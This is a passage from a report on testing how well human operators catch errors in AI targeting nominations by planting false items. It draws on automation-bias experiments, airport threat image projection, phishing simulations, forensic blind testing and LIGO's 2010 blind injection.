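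People can also recognise an error and still act on the machine's advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee doctors wrong estimates of patients' breast cancer risk. In 19.4 per cent of the cases that the trainees had graded correctly, they changed the patient's care to follow the AI. A planting programme should therefore score what operators do with the nomination, not just whether they identify the vehicle correctly, because an operator may recognise a lorry and still approve the strike.

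*EduPanel* (2026) is one of the few such experiments that report how often people refuse correct advice. It planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and rejected 10 per cent of the correct ratings. At those rates, an operator facing 1,000 nominations, 50 of them false, would catch 22 false ones and reject 95 good ones. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.1, roughly half that of the operator in the earlier example who caught 80 per cent at the same false rejection rate.

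### Being warned of errors and meeting one

Telling people that a machine makes mistakes seems to do little to stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. An older review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias in novices or experts.

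Experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology had more encouraging results for people who had experienced an error. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, software proposed a diagnosis, which students could check by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. The researchers told all the students that the software was imperfect and that they should always check its diagnoses. Half of the students received a false diagnosis at the start of the session, and all received one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct ones.

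Of the students who had not met an earlier error, 20.4 per cent followed the final false diagnosis, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had. The catch rate was therefore about 80 per cent for a first error and 95 per cent for a second. If real operators respond the same way, a programme that reveals each planted error gets only one result per operator that earlier plants have not influenced. A force that wants to know how its crews performed before testing began should analyse those first results separately. With 40 operators and a catch rate near 80 per cent, they would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

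Eleven students in all followed the final false diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw. So if a log shows that an operator opened the record of a launcher leaving, a test team can't assume that the operator understood it.

Experiencing one kind of error may protect people only against that kind. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 23 students on the same spacecraft. During training, one group's software failed to raise the alarm for two of ten faults. The other group was only told that failures could happen. The first time the software missed a fault in the main session, 18.2 per cent of the first group overlooked it, against 80 per cent of the second. By the next missed fault, the second group had caught up, with 22.2 per cent overlooking it.

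Then the software gave a false diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Experience of missed alarms had taught students to watch for them, but not to check diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which false diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch the system more closely while it reported no fault.

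This suggests, as the probe trials did, that targeting operators who have met only mislabelled lorries may not learn to look for outdated records. It also helps explain the older review's pessimistic conclusions, since general warnings fail and experience of an error helps most when the next error is of the same kind.

### When caution becomes refusal

An operator who has just approved a planted nomination may become suspicious of the next genuine one. Horowitz and Kahn note that people distrust a system more once it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. In the spacecraft experiment, students' trust fell sharply after the first false diagnosis and recovered slowly over the following correct ones, but it never reached that of students who had seen no failure.

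But lower trust made these students better supervisors. They looked at 97.4 per cent of the readings needed to check a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others, and took no detectably longer to decide. Caution was useful in the spacecraft task because the readings always showed whether the diagnosis was right. A targeting operator may check every available record and still be unsure what the vehicle is. Distrust can then lead to refusal, because further checking cannot settle the question.

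Many of the Australian cadets said they stopped trusting the AI once they noticed its first mistake. Their decisions were about as good with correct labels as with no labels, so this distrust apparently did no harm. Ignoring the AI would do more harm in a harder task, where people need its help.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians in the aircraft test rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The trial counts suggest that this figure includes people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to reject, so it is misleading as a false rejection rate.

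To detect excessive caution, a force could vary how soon seeded launchers appear after a disclosed plant and check whether operators reject more of them than usual. Laboratory results cannot settle this in advance, partly because the students and cadets believed the machine itself had failed. An operator who learns that testers invented a nomination has no new reason to distrust the software. When testers disclose a plant, they should therefore tell operators whether it replayed the software's own mistake or showed a scene the test team made up.

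### How far the catch rates vary

The following figures put the experiments on roughly the same scale. The aircraft test figures are the estimates calculated above, and the mammogram and shooting task figures are the shares of decisions that were correct when the advice was wrong.

| Task and people | Catch rate on wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Grading mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 20% |
| Grading mammograms: very experienced radiologists | 46% |
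| Judging falsely marked brain scans: inexperienced readers | 23% |
| Judging falsely marked brain scans: very experienced readers | 63% |
| Checking a spacecraft diagnosis: 23 students | 26% |
| Checking a spacecraft diagnosis: 88 students, first error | 80% |
| Checking a spacecraft diagnosis: 88 students, second error | 95% |
| Checking ratings of teaching videos: experts | 44% |
| Identifying aircraft: civilians | about 34% |
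| Identifying aircraft: West Point cadets | about 69% |
| Deciding whether to shoot: Australian cadets | 72–76% |

Planted errors can produce a measurable catch rate, but no figure in the table is a sensible default for a weapon crew. Catch rates range from 26 to 95 per cent even across the two spacecraft experiments, which used engineering students and similar software from the same institute. A commander would expect operators to miss about three errors in ten using the cadets' rate, but eight in ten using the inexperienced radiologists' rate.

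The high error rates in these experiments are another reason for caution. Almost a third of the main suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong, as was about half of the advice in the aircraft test. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate adviser than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators of software that is rarely wrong might therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than these experiments suggest. In the spacecraft experiment, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the false one than students who had seen five. That doesn't rule this out, because an operator may review thousands of nominations between one discovered error and the next.

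## Airport records: how well planted threats measure screeners

Many of the laboratory experiments tested a few dozen people for an hour or two. Airport records cover years of live work and are the only large body of evidence on how well planted items measure working screeners. A useful score must be reliable, meaning that a screener who does well on one set of planted items also does well on the next. It must also be valid, meaning that it reflects how well the screener finds real threats.

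### Hand luggage and suitcases

Hofer and Schwaninger compared the records of two groups of airport screeners. For seven months, machines projected a fictional threat item into about one in 50 of the bags that 333 cabin screeners checked at security lanes. For 16 months, about one in 30 of the images shown to 74 hold screeners, who check suitcases before loading, was planted.

The researchers measured reliability by correlating screeners' hit rates on even-numbered days with their hit rates on odd-numbered days. A correlation of 1 would mean that one set of rates predicted the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it didn't help predict the other at all. For cabin screeners, the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven. Comparing successive months gave higher correlations, but none above 0.58. For hold screeners, the correlation between even and odd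 days was 0.70 with one month of data and 0.94 with 16.

One likely reason is that the cabin images were too easy. Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, which psychologists call a ceiling effect, and much of the small remaining difference between screeners was luck.

The way the machines created the planted threats probably mattered too. Security lane machines project a threat into the image of a passenger's bag, so the same gun may be in plain view in one bag and behind a laptop in the next. Two screeners who receive that gun can therefore face tests of very different difficulty. The hold baggage system used prepared images of whole bags with the bomb already inside, so everyone who received a given image faced the same difficulty. Police experts had chosen 64 bombs, and each appeared in the image library in eight bags that ranged from easy to hard.

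The hold library also included an image of each bag without its bomb. These images made it possible to measure each screener's actual false alarm rate, which the cabin system cannot do. The rate varied substantially between screeners, so two people with the same hit rate could differ in skill.

Prepared images of bags work only where the screener cannot see the real bag. At a security lane, a screener would notice if the screen showed a suitcase while a rucksack was on the belt. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss research company, reports that airports also use prepared images for hand luggage when the screeners sit in a separate room.

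Like a hold screener, a targeting operator sees only what appears on the screen. The replay of the pipe lorry, with its original background, corresponds to a prepared bag. A false label on a live detection is closer to a projected gun, because its difficulty depends on whatever vehicle happens to be there. Replays are therefore better for measurement as well as for safety.

### A million plants at one airport

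Buser and colleagues repeated the cabin analysis with far more data. Their records covered 1,199,838 planted threats that 728 screeners saw between July 2015 and June 2019. At the planting rate of 2.9 per cent, those screeners must have inspected about 41 million images.

The researchers put each screener's plants in chronological order, paired neighbouring plants, and randomly split each pair between two halves of the data. They calculated a hit rate for each half and correlated the two rates across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times with new random splits and averaged the results. Pairing neighbouring plants means both halves cover the same weeks, so a screener's steady improvement does not show up as inconsistency.

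This correlation understates the reliability of the full record, because each half contains only half the plants. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that, and it predicts the reliability of a test of any length:

r₂ = kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, r₂ is the reliability of the new test, and k is how many times longer the new test is. In the first half-year, 93 plants per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Doubling the number of plants to 186 would raise the reliability to 0.82, and quadrupling it to 372 would raise the reliability only to 0.90.

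A reliability of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the variation in scores comes from real differences between screeners and 30 per cent from chance. The formula assumes that all plants measure the same skill and that luck on one plant doesn't affect luck on the next. These assumptions might not hold when random items appear in random bags, so Buser and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with reliabilities they had measured directly, and found that the two agreed closely.

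| Half-year | Plants needed for 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 | Screeners with too few plants for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (late 2015) | 93 | 159 | 357 | 25% |
| Third | 113 | 193 | 433 | 23% |
| Fifth | 112 | 191 | 429 | 21% |
| Seventh | 142 | 243 | 547 | 46% |
| Eighth (early 2019) | 189 | 324 | 728 | 82% |

Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups or for a first impression of a person. If a score has consequences for the individual, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The average of 345 plants per half-year would have been enough for 0.8 in every period, but never for 0.9. In the last half-year, no screener saw the 728 plants needed for 0.9.

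The number of plants needed grew because the screeners' scores became more alike. As the average hit rate rose, passing 90 per cent after the fifth half-year, the random error in the scores shrank, but the differences between screeners shrank faster. This made the scores a less reliable way to tell screeners apart. The screeners may have become better at detecting threats, or they may only have become familiar with the images. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

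Reliability describes how well a test ranks people, not how precisely it measures any one of them. If a screener finds 85 per cent of 93 planted threats, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval still extends about 7 percentage points to either side.

The reliability of a single plant equals the correlation within operators, which was only 0.01 to 0.02 at the airport. In a force whose operators differed more widely, the correlation might be 0.1, as in the earlier examples. Then 21 plants per operator would give a reliability of 0.7, and 81 would give 0.9, so a commander could tell stronger operators from weaker ones fairly quickly. But with 21 plants and a catch rate near 80 per cent, each operator's rate would still be uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way.

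### Smuggled weapons as a check

The airport also ran covert tests, and Buser and colleagues used those in which auditors had hidden the item in baggage. For each test, they calculated the screener's hit rate on planted threats during the half-year before and after it. They estimated how well that rate predicted the test result, allowing for the type of item, the checkpoint, the machine and the difficulty of the test.

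Screeners with better TIP scores found more of the smuggled items. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation above average had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. At those odds, a 79 per cent chance of passing would become about 85 per cent.

The paper gives the number of covert tests as 1,184 in one place and 1,194 in another, and the number of screeners as 468 or 474. These differences are too small to matter much. The counts for guns, bombs, knives and other items add up to 1,483, which is harder to explain. Still, the estimate stayed about the same when the researchers used only screeners with at least four covert tests.

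The average hit rate in covert tests was 0.79, lower than on TIP. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who finds 90 per cent of planted threats to find 90 per cent of real ones. TIP scores therefore seem useful for comparing screeners or tracking them over time, but they exaggerate how many threats screeners find.

The difficulty of the covert test mattered much more than the screener's TIP score. According to the model's coefficients, an average screener would find 82 per cent of guns in the easiest tests but only 35 per cent in the hardest. Hindsight may explain some of this gap, because the airport's quality team reassessed each test's difficulty afterwards and may have been more likely to call an item hard if the screener had missed it.

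Earlier evidence was less clear. Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018), in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, tested US airport screeners with 72 simulated bags on a tablet and found that those who did well were faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues report that the research also compared TIP scores with covert test results, finding a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. Mitroff's team concluded that the validity of TIP remained unclear. Mixed results are unsurprising when each person takes only a few covert tests. A screener who takes two can score only 0, 50 or 100 per cent, which makes the covert test score a very unreliable check on TIP.

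Both research groups have commercial ties. Mitroff and Sharpe declared in a 2017 poster on the same work that they co-own a company assessing aviation security performance. Schwaninger, who co-wrote most of the TIP studies described here, was chairman of CASRA in 2018, which was then selling software for analysing TIP records. The positive result comes from one airport, and it would be more convincing if an independent group repeated it elsewhere.

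Covert tests also vary widely in difficulty. IFSEC Global reported in 2017 that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons through US checkpoints more than 70 per cent of the time, and that a similar investigation two years earlier had found a failure rate of 95 per cent. The screeners in Buser's study missed 21 per cent of test items, counting only those in baggage. The American figures come from government investigators testing whole checkpoints, while the European airport in Buser's study tested its own staff. A commander who checks results from planted nominations against another test needs to know who designed that test and how hard they tried to fool the operators.

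### Busy periods and long sessions

With enough planted threats, an airport can see when performance falls as well as who performs poorly. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed TIP records from screening sessions of up to 30 minutes. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that they found the hit rate fell by 2 percentage points during a session, but only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, or one every 11 seconds. According to CASRA, the decline began after ten minutes. The records contained no false alarm rate, so the screeners may have become worse at recognising threats or more reluctant to stop a bag.

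Buser's thesis includes a four-month field study that helps separate these explanations. In a remote room, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time, instead of the 20 minutes EU rules normally allow. They saw more than 6,000 planted threats among about 250,000 images. Here too, their hit rate fell during a session only when the workload was high. As it fell, they decided faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search. Buser concludes that they had become less ready to reject a bag but had not lost the ability to recognise a threat.

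If targeting operators also become less ready to reject under pressure, they will approve more false nominations in the hours when the most nominations arrive. But even a team that plants at all hours would struggle to measure an effect as small as the airport's. By the usual formula, distinguishing a 90 per cent catch rate from an 88 per cent rate takes about 3,800 plants in quiet periods and another 3,800 in busy ones. At a 3 per cent planting rate, operators would have to review more than 250,000 nominations to see that many plants.

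### Plants that look artificial

Some TIP images don't look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 images from its machines. The screeners judged that 24 per cent contained an artefact, a visible flaw that can reveal that the threat was planted, and that 26 per cent showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. They found at least one of these problems in 34 per cent of the images.

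Nearly all the artefacts came from the position of the projected item. Some were placement artefacts, where the item seemed to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe, and others were alignment artefacts, where it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. An artefact or unrealistic scenario appeared in 8 per cent of images when the machine projected the threat into a bag, and in 65 per cent when it projected it onto loose items in a tray.

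These ratings may miss some flaws. Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so they can't be sure what one should look like, and an artefact might affect people who never consciously notice it.

An image can look artificial without being easier to catch. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) gave 83 other screeners a simulated search task with the same images. They analysed the results with a path model, a set of linked equations that estimates how each image feature affects the other features and the chance of a miss.

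Alignment artefacts made threats easier to find, but placement artefacts had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that people notice an object's odd angle before they know what the object is, but notice that a bomb passes through a shoe only after they have found the bomb. The overall effect was small. The model predicts that the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent without alignment artefacts.

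Easy backgrounds distorted the score much more. When the researchers excluded images with little clutter, the hit rate was about 10 points lower. Somebody smuggling a bomb would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so the plants overestimate the hit rate mainly because many are badly hidden. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about which features cause which, so an experiment that varied the artefacts directly would be stronger evidence.

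The software's checks can also make the sample of plants less representative. In *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance*, Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues analysed 16,329 plants and found that screeners missed more items when they saw them from an unusual angle or behind other objects. They also noted that cancelled projections had probably removed certain bags, such as small ones, from the sample. A targeting system that cancels a plant whenever another record contradicts it would also remove the cases with the most supporting data, which may be the easiest to judge.

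The airport results suggest that, for a team making false nominations, choosing a lorry that resembles a launcher matters more than retouching its shadow. But artefacts could be a bigger problem in targeting than at an airport. A screener has to find the bomb before noticing that it passes through a shoe, while a targeting operator starts with a box around the vehicle and can examine it closely for flaws.

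The direct way to measure how much easier planted threats are to catch than real ones is to test the same screeners on both. Monichetti and Snyder (2000) proposed this for the FAA in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image*. Screeners would examine real threats, projected items and prepared bags, and the researchers would compare hits and false alarms for each. The plan contains no results.

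### Learning the library and working to the score

Screeners may also learn to recognise individual plants. At Buser's airport, an average screener saw about 690 plants a year from two libraries of roughly 250 items each, so each item came up between one and three times a year, depending on how many items the libraries shared. That seems too rarely for screeners to memorise most of the library, although they might remember the stranger items or hear about them from colleagues.

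According to CASRA, EU rules address this problem by requiring a minimum number of images and yearly replacements. They also cap a library's overall hit rate so that its images cannot become too easy. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent. A drop in the next period's scores may then reflect the harder images, so an airport that wants to follow performance over time should keep some of the old ones.

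A targeting force would use up its replays faster. An operator who reviews 200 nominations a shift, 3 per cent of them planted, would see every replay in a library of 100 in about 17 shifts.

Disclosing plants creates a different risk. When a screener presses the button and the machine reports that it projected nothing, the screener may assume the bag is safe, even though the suspicious object must be real. Buser and colleagues consider this a danger when screeners see threats only through TIP, and recommend frequent covert tests so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

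The same mistake could be deadly in targeting. An operator who rejects the pipe lorry and receives no message learns that the nomination was not a plant. The operator may then conclude that the vehicle must be a launcher and approve it. But the missing message means only that the nomination came from the software, which also makes mistakes. Training should cover this case, and the system could require a second person to agree before anyone reverses a rejection.

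Scores also affect screeners' jobs. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that EU rules require extra training for low scorers, who must also pass an image test before they can return to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

With few plants, many of these decisions will be wrong. Suppose the threshold is 75 per cent and a screener's true hit rate is 80 per cent. The screener has about a 9 per cent chance of falling below the threshold with 100 plants, and about a 1 per cent chance with 345. CASRA's software can set a minimum number of plants and mark anyone who has seen fewer for re-evaluation instead of failing them. It can also add the items a screener missed to their next training session, which is probably a better use of a noisy score than a penalty.

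A threshold for hits alone would encourage screeners to raise more alarms, so the software also checks how often they raise alarms on bags without planted threats. At the airport that Hofer and Schwaninger studied, that rate ranged from 0 to 19 per cent across cabin screeners. Targeting operators would likewise need both a minimum catch rate and a maximum false rejection rate.

### What a targeting force could copy

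The methods for measuring reliability would work equally well for planted nominations. A force could split each operator's plants into halves and use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate how many plants a reliable score requires. The evidence of validity is harder to transfer because the machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automatic explosive detection, so screeners decided without any suggestion from software. The results show that people who find planted threats also tend to find smuggled ones, but not that people who refuse planted nominations also tend to refuse the software's real errors.

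To test that, a force would need its own version of the covert test. It could park a lorry loaded with pipes on a closed training range, fly a drone over it and wait for the software to make the mistake by itself. The nomination would be a real machine error without any artefacts, and the team would know exactly what the vehicle was. The test would still need a release block, and the team might have to try several vehicles before the software got one wrong.

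If the correlation between the two kinds of score were 0.31, as in Mitroff's more favourable dataset, a force would need about 80 operators to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Most military units would have to pool their results to reach that number.

Airports also have far more cases than targeting operations. The screeners at Buser's airport inspected an average of about 28,000 images a day for four years. If 40 targeting operators reviewed 1,000 nominations a day between them and 3 per cent were plants, each would see fewer than one plant a day. Each operator would need about four months to see the 93 plants that gave a reliability of 0.7 at the airport, and about 16 months to see the 357 that gave 0.9. If the operators differed enough for 21 plants to be enough, each would need four weeks.

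Airport screening also changed little while the records accumulated, since passengers carried similar bags in 2015 and 2019. A targeting operator's work may change within those four months, and early and late planted nominations would then measure performance on different tasks.

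## Planted tests in other workplaces: phishing, forensic laboratories and physics

Workplaces other than airports also plant false items in live work. Many employers send their staff fraudulent emails, a crime laboratory in Houston gives its analysts fictional cases, and in 2010 a few physicists hid a fake signal in their colleagues' data. In all three settings, people could miss a planted item or mistake it for the real thing without doing lasting harm.

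### Fake emails and the lessons attached to them

Phishing emails imitate messages from a bank, an employer or a colleague to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Employers send their staff harmless versions to see who falls for them, and anyone who clicks usually lands on a page explaining the mistake.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Employees clicked on 5.7 per cent of the emails, but 32 per cent of employees clicked at least once. A quarter of employees did something dangerous, such as entering a password.

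The company randomly assigned half of the employees to see a training page whenever they failed. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the half that saw no page. In a later survey, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent said the company was protecting them from bad emails. This feeling of safety may explain the difference, but only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey.

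The same misunderstanding would be dangerous in targeting. An operator who approves a planted nomination and then learns that the release block stopped it may assume that the block also stops real mistakes. The disclosure message should say that the block would not have stopped a real nomination.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found a small benefit from training among 19,789 employees of a Californian hospital system. Over eight monthly tests, staff who saw training after failing a test had a failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower than that of a control group, who saw only an error page. More than half the training sessions lasted ten seconds or less. By the eighth test, 56 per cent of staff had failed at least once, including hundreds who had passed the first seven.

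Each additional static training page a person completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of failing a later test. Only people who fail repeatedly can complete several pages, so they may have been more susceptible to begin with. But Ho and colleagues found no such increase for interactive training, which suggests that the static pages may have contributed to the increase.

The main difficulty in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) is also separating the effect of failing a test from existing differences between people who fail and people who don't. The researchers analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff. People who clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not clicked. Much of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. The researchers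 estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Training pages that urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this increase.

Tóth (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, reports a much more favourable result: a year-long programme of simulated emails and training for over 1,300 employees at 20 organisations halved the rate of successful attacks within six months. Ho and colleagues warn that a rate can also fall because later emails are easier to recognise, so a fall over time is convincing evidence for training only when compared with an untrained control group.

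Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, offer a possible explanation for the mixed results. They sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Training pages improved later performance, but a simple warning about the consequences of failing worked at least as well. They conclude that employees benefited from the reminder that phishing exists, since few read the training material. Rewards for reporting simulated emails did not help.

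The control groups in these experiments also received simulated emails, because the researchers needed the emails to measure performance. The experiments therefore show the effect of adding a lesson or a warning to a planted test. In the laboratory, artificial signals made people better at spotting real ones, but these experiments don't show whether simulated emails alone do the same for real phishing.

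### Why the failure rate follows the email

The choice of email affected the failure rate far more than training did. In the hospital tests, 1.8 per cent of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, and 30.8 per cent for one about a change to holiday policy. An employer that sent the first in spring and the second in autumn would see failures rise seventeenfold even if its staff had not changed.

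The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed a scale for rating how hard these emails are to detect. In the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, Dawkins and Jacobs (2023) tell raters to count visible cues of 23 kinds, such as spelling mistakes and links that hide their true address, and then score how well the email's story fits the recipients' work. An email with few cues and a good fit is hard to detect. NIST warns that without such a rating, a low click rate can create a false sense of security, because the emails may have been too easy to detect.

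*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested the scale on 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. The click rate was 7.0 per cent for easy emails and 15.0 per cent for hard ones, while training had no significant effect. But difficulty explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who clicked. The scale is therefore useful for comparing the average click rates of different emails, but poor at predicting whether any one person will click.

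A targeting force could rate planted nominations in a similar way. Raters would count the details that distinguish the pipe lorry from a launcher, such as the civilian cab and the open pipe ends, and score how plausible a launcher would be at that place and time. The plausibility score would vary between units, because a crew that has just heard that launchers are moving through the district will probably find the same lorry harder to reject.

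A low click rate may also mean that people never looked at the email. In the university campaigns that tracked this, recipients opened only 35 per cent of messages, and across all campaigns they reported fewer than 6 per cent. Someone who ignores an email passes the test without detecting anything. A targeting system should therefore record nominations that expire unanswered separately from those an operator rejects.

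The software that handles a planted test can also distort the result. In the first experiment by Lain and colleagues, short warnings that the email program displayed above simulated emails cut clicks from 3,964 to 1,427. But the company put the new warnings only on simulated emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. At the hospital, Ho and colleagues had to discard clicks made by Microsoft's automatic link checker, and a misconfigured filter quarantined nearly all the emails meant for one control group in each of two months.

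Staff at both workplaces knew that tests could happen but not when. The hospital also assured its staff that failures would not affect their employment. Even so, Lain's partner company had to cancel one simulated email, a fake request from the chief executive, because it caused confusion. The company could cancel the email without much damage, but a targeting force might not notice similar confusion until somebody had acted on it.

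### Fictional cases in a crime laboratory

Forensic analysts, like targeting operators, often never find out whether a past judgement was correct. Accreditation rules require periodic proficiency tests, but analysts know when they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore began submitting fictional cases as ordinary work in 2015.

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, explains how the laboratory conceals the tests. Case managers pass evidence from the people who request an analysis, such as police officers, to the analysts who perform it. Because the analysts have no direct contact with the requesters, they cannot easily tell that a case is fictional. The test also covers the packaging, storage and handling of evidence, which an ordinary proficiency test may skip.

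Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) announced its blind testing programme in a press release, saying that analysts in five sections would not know whether they were doing real casework or taking a test. Between 2015 and 2018, the centre submitted 973 blind samples and completed 901. Analysts recognised 51 of the completed samples as tests, or about 6 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because some analysts may have had suspicions that they never mentioned.

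The laboratory also plants samples that contain no alcohol. They made up 89 of the 317 blind blood samples reported in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*. The other 228 had one of five concentrations, starting at 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the usual American limit for drivers. A laboratory that planted only positive samples could not tell a careful analyst from one who found alcohol in everything. Seeded launchers serve the same purpose in targeting.

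Firearms examiners decide whether the same gun fired different bullets or cartridge cases. *Preliminary Results from a Blind Testing Program in Firearms Examination* describes mock cases that supplement the declared tests, and CSAFE, a centre for forensic statistics, counts 51 of them between 2015 and 2021. The examiners made 570 determinations in these cases, and none were unsatisfactory. But in 40 per cent of the comparisons that had a definite correct answer, they reported the evidence as inconclusive.

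With no errors in 570 determinations, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is 0.5 per cent if all the determinations were independent. If determinations within a case tend to be right or wrong together, so that only the 51 cases count as independent, the limit is 5.7 per cent. Examiners could also avoid a mistake by declining to decide, which makes the perfect record weaker evidence of accuracy. Targeting operators could do much the same by asking for another drone pass.

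A mistaken report on a fictional case could do harm if it reached investigators or a court. Case managers can presumably also help prevent this, because they can hold back a report that has no real requester. Analysts may also need to search police databases, and a planted fingerprint that resembled a real person's could produce a false lead. A laboratory therefore has to keep its test records separate, but it usually has days or weeks to catch a mistake before anyone acts on it.

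The law review article reports that Houston set up the programme without a substantial budget increase, but that smaller laboratories without a dedicated quality control department would find this harder. The cost was low partly because the pace was slow. Fifty-one firearms cases in five and a half years is fewer than one a month, far too few to score individual examiners.

### The false discovery of 2010

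The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory (LIGO) looks for gravitational waves, ripples in space-time so faint that they move its mirrors by much less than the width of a proton. Nobody had detected one directly by 2010. LIGO and its European partner, Virgo, had agreed that a small team could secretly add fake signals to the data, or choose to add none. Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, a first-hand account by two LIGO scientists, says that about five people knew the secret. They could imitate a gravitational wave by nudging part of the detector with a magnetic field. The equipment recorded each nudge in data channels that everyone else had promised not to open.

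On 16 September 2010, the alert system picked up a strong signal, apparently from two black holes merging. Nine people discussed it on a conference call for about half an hour, then directed robotic telescopes towards its apparent source. Hundreds of scientists spent the next six months looking for another explanation. They calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence only once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing the discovery.

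LIGO reports that scientists unanimously approved a paper on the signal in March 2011, with about 300 people in the room and 100 watching by video. LIGO's director then opened a sealed envelope and revealed that the signal was fake.

The team had planned this order of events. *LIGO-Virgo “firedrills”* (Katsavounidis, 2021) describes rules under which the paper would have gone to a journal unchanged if the envelope had been empty. The scientists completed every step that a real discovery required, and learned the truth just before they could make a public claim that would have been hard to take back.

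The telescopes had already spent time looking for a collision that never happened. This did little harm to astronomy, but in targeting, a commander may divert a drone or a convoy in response to a planted nomination, so whoever planted it has to disclose that it is false before anyone acts on it.

The fake signal also contained mistakes. The team had meant to imitate a neutron star merging with a black hole, but an outdated model made the signal look like two merging black holes. A sign error in the data for one detector shifted the signal's apparent position in the sky. Analysts recovered the intended values once they knew about the bugs. A similar error in the coordinates of a planted nomination could place a fictional launcher on a real village, so the second person who checks each plant should also check its position.

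Knowing that a signal might be fake affected how people treated it. Slides from LIGO (2017) include a joke about choosing between a Nobel Prize and a good night's sleep, since anyone could dismiss the event as "probably a blind injection" and go to bed. The two scientists writing in Nautilus thought the uncertainty was healthy because it restrained both those eager to believe and those eager to dismiss. Katsavounidis, however, warns that the possibility of a fake may make analysts less attentive, and suggests limiting tests to a short, announced period and revealing the answer quickly.

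The doubts lasted for years. When LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, the injection programme was not running, and a member of the 2010 team said so within hours. His colleagues asked to see the secret data channel anyway, and checked dozens of other channels in case a disgruntled insider had faked the signal. But the earlier exercise helped, because they could reuse its checklist and had already agreed on what would count as enough evidence.

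An operator looking at a real launcher may have seconds to rule out a test, whereas physicists could spend hours, which strengthens the case for a button that suspends testing. Records must also identify planted tests afterwards. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, a page in the public data archive, still lists the time of the 2010 fake alongside five other blind injections and injection tests, so that later researchers do not mistake it for a discovery.

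### An accidental test in child welfare

A software fault can accidentally produce something like a planted test. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them software that scored each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the software marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to refuse. A fault then made some scores wrong, often because the software read information about a family as zero.

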